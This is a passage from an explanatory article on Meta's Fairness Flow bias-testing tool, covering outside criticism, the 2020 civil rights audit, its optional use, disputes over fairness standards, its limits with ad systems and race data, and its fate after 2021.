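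If the test finds that individual labelers are too strict or too lenient, a company could use incentives to correct them. Bakalar and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people shift their thresholds when given an incentive. If the problem is widespread, they recommend examining the guidelines, how the company selects labelers, and whether those labelers are representative.

### The objections of Cook and Keyes

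VentureBeat published criticism from two outside researchers on the day Facebook released its description of the tool. One of them, Mike Cook, an AI researcher at Queen Mary University of London, argued that "garbage in, garbage out" still applies, because if the data is bad, Fairness Flow shows only that the model's results match it.

This criticism of the model test is fair, and Facebook concedes the assumption behind it in its own post. It is less fair to the tool as a whole, because the label test checks the input labels. By comparing labelers with experts, it can show whether labelers are harsher on one group than the experts are.

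Cook's example was a different kind of problem. He suggested that if mostly men click on advertisements for technology jobs, Facebook's standards might allow it to show those advertisements mainly to men. The labels here are accurate because the men did click, so an expert would have nothing to correct. The question is whether a company should use clicks to decide who sees a job. Bakalar and colleagues explicitly leave the choice of label out of their definition of label bias, and would treat this as a question about the product's goals. That is reasonable, but it means a team could pass both of Fairness Flow's tests and still have the problem Cook described.

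Os Keyes, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, objected that the tool compares everyone with a single version of the truth, when accuracy might mean different things to labelers in Dubai, Germany and Kosovo. Keyes also asked where Facebook's experts came from and what made them experts.

Facebook's best reply is that a written policy is meant to set a single standard. Its earlier account of how it reviews posts, *Hard Questions* (2018), stated that in theory two people who reviewed the same post would always make the same decision. If a labeler in Dubai and one in Germany disagree about whether a post breaks the same rule, at least one has misapplied it or the rule is unclear. Bakalar and colleagues assign the separate question of whether the rule suits both places to the people who write policy.

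But applying a rule often takes local knowledge, for instance to tell a hateful slur from a group's own use of the word. An expert who doesn't know the community could get this wrong, and if the labelers made the same mistake, the test would record agreement. People's backgrounds probably affect such judgements. *Toward Annotator Group Bias in Crowdsourcing* (2021) compared labels that people from different demographic groups had given to the same items, and found obvious gaps in how often each group chose the positive label.

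Even a well-informed expert may not be able to determine the correct label for some content. Quiñonero Candela told ThePrint that people often don't agree on whether a story is false. When he described the Indian election work to Weights & Biases, he said deciding what should count as ground truth would be "a very long conversation".

Facebook admitted that expert labels "can embed their own biases" and said that its method focuses on bias from the general labeling process. That doesn't answer Keyes's question. The company did not say where its experts came from, how it chose them or how often they disagreed. Repeating the test with experts from a different region could show how much the choice of experts matters, by checking whether the same groups still appeared to face a stricter standard.

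Keyes also doubted whether the tool could handle people who belong to several groups at once. Bakalar and colleagues allow for comparing intersections of groups. Engineers supply the group for each post, so they could enter "women over 40" as one group, but each smaller group needs its own expert labels.

Other methods don't need to treat any rater as correct. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) used one that jointly estimates how hateful each comment is and how strict each rater is. This method was the basis for a collection of 50,070 comments rated by 11,143 people. It avoids having to choose experts, but it still puts every comment on a single scale of hatefulness, so it wouldn't fully satisfy Keyes either. Replacing the human labelers with AI wouldn't remove the need for a test. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate comments from the collection, the models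 differed systematically from the human raters in how strict they were and how they responded to the identity of the group a comment targeted.

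## Who used Fairness Flow, and what it could not reach

Fairness Flow tests models and labels only when a team chooses to run it. In May 2018, Kloumann told the F8 audience that any engineer at Facebook could use the tool. Two years later, outside auditors reported that some teams still had no access to it.

### The 2020 civil rights audit

Under pressure from civil rights groups and members of Congress, Facebook accepted a civil rights audit, led by Laura Murphy, a civil rights and civil liberties expert, with a team from the law firm Relman Colfax. In their final report, published in July 2020, the auditors wrote that Facebook had "just begun to pilot" Fairness Flow and accompanying guidelines. Use was voluntary, some teams couldn't get the tool, and Facebook had applied it only a limited number of times. The company hoped to offer it to more teams in the following months.

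This is hard to reconcile with what Kloumann had said. The explanation may be that the 2020 tool was largely new, since Hao reports that the Responsible AI team had spent two years building out Kloumann's original. But if any engineer really could plug into the tool in 2018, it should have had more than a handful of uses by 2020.

The auditors gave two examples of use, both from Facebook. One was the Indian election classifier, and the other was Portal, a video-calling device with a camera that automatically keeps people in the frame. Facebook noticed that the camera tracked people of some genders and skin tones less well, so it built test datasets that represented them better and used these to improve the camera.

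The auditors credited the guidelines for those datasets and did not say anyone had run Fairness Flow on the camera. Engineers may have done so, since the tool can compare a face-detection model's accuracy across skin tones. But Facebook's March 2021 description of the tool also mentions the Portal work without connecting the two. Portal is therefore better evidence for testing products on varied groups of people than for Fairness Flow.

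The auditors could not easily check either example, because their remit covered only the United States and the main Facebook app, which excluded Portal and an Indian election. They also wrote that they could not judge whether the pilots worked, because the pilots were so new and the auditors had not had full access to the details.

The auditors wanted Facebook to go beyond voluntary use. They wanted it to test existing models regularly and to require every team that built models to follow guidance on bias and take training on it. Facebook had pointed out that experts still disagreed about how to measure bias. The auditors answered that experts might never agree, and that the company could already require steps of known value, such as using inclusive datasets and questioning a model's assumptions.

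Facebook had begun one other pilot in December 2019, which let product teams take fairness concerns to a group of specialists. It was also voluntary and relied on teams to notice those concerns. A team that looked only at its model's overall accuracy might never have noticed any.

### Instagram and ads

By March 2021, Facebook said Fairness Flow was available to product teams across the company and named two places where teams were using it.

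Instagram's Equity team had introduced model cards, documents that explain how to use a model appropriately and so reduce the risk of unintended harm. The cards included a bias assessment made with Fairness Flow. Instagram already used the cards across its integrity systems, which deal with harmful content, and the Equity team aimed to have them for all Instagram models by the end of 2022.

This was the most promising of Facebook's public plans for the tool. If every model needs a card and every card needs a bias assessment, nobody has to remember to run the test. But Facebook didn't say what would happen when an assessment found a gap, or whether a bad result could stop a launch.

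The company had also started to use Fairness Flow to look for errors in its ads system. It had a legal reason to do so, because in 2019 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development had accused Facebook of using algorithms that inferred traits such as race from users' data and chose who saw housing ads on that basis.

### The consequences of optional use

In its post, Facebook said that using the tool was "currently optional", though encouraged wherever it worked. Hao, writing the same month, found that none of the teams working directly on the news feed, ads or other products had to test their models for fairness. The teams' pay incentives still depended on engagement and growth.

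A new model did have to pass a different test, which measured user engagement. Its team released it to a small share of users and measured the change in likes, comments and shares. If engagement fell too far, the company discarded the model. An engineer who also ran Fairness Flow might find a problem that delayed the launch, and apparently would not be rewarded for finding it.

Keyes, who also objected to the tool's reliance on experts, was scathing about its optional use. Keyes summed up the toolkit for VentureBeat as if speaking for Facebook, saying "we don't even make everyone do the thing".

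Facebook had already said in its own post that it intended to require comprehensive fairness assessments. It said it first had to develop tools, guidelines and processes that covered all its uses of AI and allowed for the ethical questions each product raised. This argument has some merit, because a badly chosen requirement, such as equal error rates for every moderation model, can do harm.

But this explains only why Facebook couldn't require one test for every model. It already had recommended methods for binary classifiers, so it could have required the teams building them to run the tool and explain any gap, without telling them which gaps to close.

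Facebook's treatment of privacy also weakens the excuse. Privacy risks vary between products too, yet Facebook had agreed in a settlement with the Federal Trade Commission to review every new or changed product for them. Meta (2021), in *Meta's Progress on Civil Rights Audit Commitments*, described a dedicated review team and an independent assessor who reported on the program. Facebook listed fairness among the guiding principles for these reviews, but it never said that reviewers asked for Fairness Flow results. The most likely reason for the difference is that a regulator had demanded the privacy reviews.

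### The misinformation dispute

Mandatory testing would not have settled what counted as fair. Members of Kaplan's policy team wanted misinformation models to affect conservatives no more than liberals, a standard that contradicted the tool's documentation.

According to Hao, the policy team checked this with the "traits" that Facebook attached to each user's profile, about 200 in all, some supplied by users and others estimated by models. From these, the team assembled groups of people who engaged with conservative pages and posts, then examined how a moderation model would affect what those people posted.

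Suppose conservatives and liberals each write 10,000 posts, and 300 of the conservative posts and 100 of the liberal posts are false. A perfect detector would flag only those 400. To affect both sides equally, it would have to ignore 200 false conservative posts, flag 200 accurate liberal posts, or do some of each. (The arithmetic would be the same with the sides reversed.) That is why the researcher who told Hao about the blocked medical misinformation detector said that fixing it as the policy team wanted would leave it with "literally no impact on the actual problem".

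The policy team might have made its demand because it reasonably worried that labelers were quicker to call a conservative post false. Fairness Flow's label test could check for this, unlike a comparison of flag counts.

Much of the dispute predates Fairness Flow's adoption, and none of it involves anyone misusing the tool. MIT Technology Review corrected a line in Hao's article that had suggested Kaplan used it, but maintained that members of his team had asked for models to be retrained in ways that contradicted the Responsible AI team's guidelines. The spokesperson who denied a pattern said that the cases reported in the Washington Post, the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times were individual instances that had been "mischaracterized". The account of the blocked detector comes from only one former researcher, whose own work had gone through these reviews.

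If that account is right, the policy team could stop a launch while the Responsible AI team could only publish advice. Requiring engineers to run the tool would not have changed that unless Facebook had also enforced the guidelines on how to read the results.

### Models and systems outside its range

Facebook acknowledged that Fairness Flow couldn't analyze every kind of model. It worked mainly for supervised models, which learn from labeled examples. Many newer models are self-supervised and learn from unlabeled data, for instance by predicting missing words. Engineers could test a spam classifier built on top of such a model, because its predictions have labels to compare with. But they would have no such labels for the underlying model, which might associate a nationality with crime. Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, had said that these systems might need further training on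 data chosen to remove their biases.

The tool also examined one model at a time. Bakalar and colleagues warn that some problems can emerge only when models interact, and that good results for each part may be weak evidence that the whole system is fair. They knew of no established method for measuring fairness in such systems.

Meta's *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023), for example, describes an advertising system made up of hundreds of interacting models. The system holds an auction each time a user is about to see an ad. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking, and then accounts for the ad's quality. The ad with the highest total wins.

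Fairness Flow can test a model's predictions of how often people will click on an ad. If the model underestimates how often women will click, women will see the ad too rarely. Meta wrote that it was using "tools like Fairness Flow" to look for such faults, but did not say whether it had found any.

Accurate predictions can still lead to unequal results. Suppose an employer bids $1 per click, and the model correctly predicts that men and women each have a 2% chance of clicking. Ignoring ad quality, the job ad is worth 2 cents in each auction. Suppose also that a clothing company's ad is worth 3 cents when the user is a woman, and no rival ad is worth more than 1 cent when the user is a man. Only men will see the job ad, even though a test of its click predictions would show no problem.

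Meta built a separate tool for this problem, the Variance Reduction System, which it announced as part of a June 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice. The system compares the people who have seen a housing, job or credit ad with the people who were eligible to see it. If women make up 50% of the eligible audience but only 30% of the views, the system changes how it boosts the ad in later auctions, whatever the cause of the gap, then measures again. It needs many views to work well. If it measures after every 15 views, an ad with 15,000 views gets 1,000 rounds of adjustment, but an ad with 150 views gets only 10.

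This is close to the equal-impact standard that the Responsible AI team had rejected for misinformation. The two positions are compatible, because removing a true post is a mistake and showing somebody a job ad is not. People's clicks may also reflect past discrimination, which an accurate prediction would perpetuate. Meta left open whether an ad should reach groups evenly when their interest in it really differs.

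Outsiders have been able to study Meta's Variance Reduction System. Upturn's *Minimum Standards and an Evaluation of Meta’s Variance Reduction System* (2025) summarizes for lawyers and enforcement agencies an analysis by researchers at Princeton and the University of Southern California. No comparable outside evaluation of Fairness Flow is known.

Some harms involve no gap between groups. According to an internal Facebook presentation from 2016, 64% of all joins to extremist groups were due to the company's own recommendation tools. Ellery Roberts Biddle of Ranking Digital Rights, a nonprofit that studies technology companies, asked Hao, "If everyone gets the recommendation, does that mean it was fair?"

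### Groups without data

Fairness Flow can compare only groups that Facebook has data on. The company asked users for their age and gender, but Bakalar and colleagues wrote that internet platforms rarely collect or infer race, ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation. They admitted that they had sometimes been unable to analyze certain groups because they lacked data.

Hao, however, lists race among the traits that users supplied or models estimated. Facebook may have considered those estimates too crude or too sensitive for fairness work, but it didn't explain the discrepancy.

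In November 2021 Meta proposed two ways to measure differences by race in the United States. *Race Data Measurement and Meta’s Commitment to Fair and Inclusive Products* (Austin, 2021) announced them, and *How Meta is working to assess fairness in relation to race* (Alao, Bogen and colleagues, 2021) gave the technical details. Tannen, who had co-written the description of Fairness Flow, was one of the technical paper's five authors.

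One method uses census figures to estimate race from surnames and ZIP codes. Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white, and Black Americans are twice as likely as white Americans to live in a certain ZIP code. For someone with that name and address, the odds go from 60:40 to 120:40, which is a 75% chance of being Black. Meta planned to use only totals, so among 1,000 such people, it would count about 750 as Black without deciding which ones.

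The other method was a voluntary survey, which Meta began offering to US Instagram users in July 2022. According to Meta's *Assessing fairness of our products while protecting people's privacy*, the survey had one question, about race or ethnicity. The polling company YouGov ran it. Three universities and a technology company, Oasis Labs, each held a piece of every encrypted answer. In a simplified version of this technique, the answer "1" might be split into 47, −12, −30 and −4, which add up to 1. Each number is meaningless alone, but the four organizations can jointly calculate totals without anyone seeing an individual's answer.

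Both methods have errors. People who choose to answer a survey may differ from those who don't, and Bakalar and colleagues expected inferred characteristics to put far more people in the wrong group than self-reports do. These grouping errors can hide bias. Suppose a model wrongly removes 6% of Black users' benign posts and 2% of white users'. If a fifth of the posts in each estimated group really came from the other group, the measured rates would be 5.2% and 2.8%, and a gap of 4 percentage points would look like 2.4. This assumes the grouping errors are unrelated to the model's errors. If they are related, the measured gap could be too small or too large.

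By January 2023, Meta was using the surname method in its Variance Reduction System. In *Meta's progress and learnings in AI fairness and transparency* (2023), Meta also reported progress with the Instagram survey, but gave no results on whether Instagram worked differently for people of different races. It did not say whether either method supplied data to Fairness Flow.

### The tool after 2021

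In June 2021 Facebook repeated that it wanted to eventually extend "similar measurement" to all its AI products. Product teams within its AI organization were beginning to adopt fairness goals, and Facebook aimed to require such goals across the company later.

That November, Meta reported that it had carried out 65 of the 117 recommendations from its civil rights audit, according to Engadget's *Meta is still working on changes recommended* (2021). But it listed the mandatory company-wide process for finding bias, the regular testing of models and the mandatory training for AI teams as "under evaluation". Austin (2023), in *An Update on Meta’s Civil Rights Progress*, later announced civil rights training for employees across the company, which is different from training engineers to find bias in models. Meta is not known to have announced that Fairness Flow, or any equivalent test, became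 compulsory.

There is also no known statement on whether Instagram met its goal of a model card for every model by the end of 2022. Meta's review of that year, published in January 2023, discusses model cards only for research models such as the chatbot BlenderBot. If Instagram had met the goal, Meta would probably have mentioned it there, so the omission is weak evidence that it did not.

Meta laid off some members of its Responsible AI team in 2023, as TechTarget's *Possible reasons for Meta disbanding its responsible AI team* recounts, and split up the rest that November. Most moved to the company's generative AI team and others to AI infrastructure, according to Verdict's *Meta disbands Responsible AI team to focus more on generative AI* (2023). Meta representative Jon Carvill said in IBTimes UK's *Meta Splits Up Its Responsible AI Team* that they would continue to support responsible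 AI work across the company. Meta did not say who would maintain Fairness Flow.

The January 2023 paper on ads is the latest known Meta document to name the tool, and no mention from 2024 to 2026 is known. Companies rarely announce that they have retired internal software, so it is unclear whether Meta still uses the tool. However, Tax and colleagues reported in 2025 a lack of guidelines on choosing groups, which would be surprising if testing models group by group had become a routine requirement.
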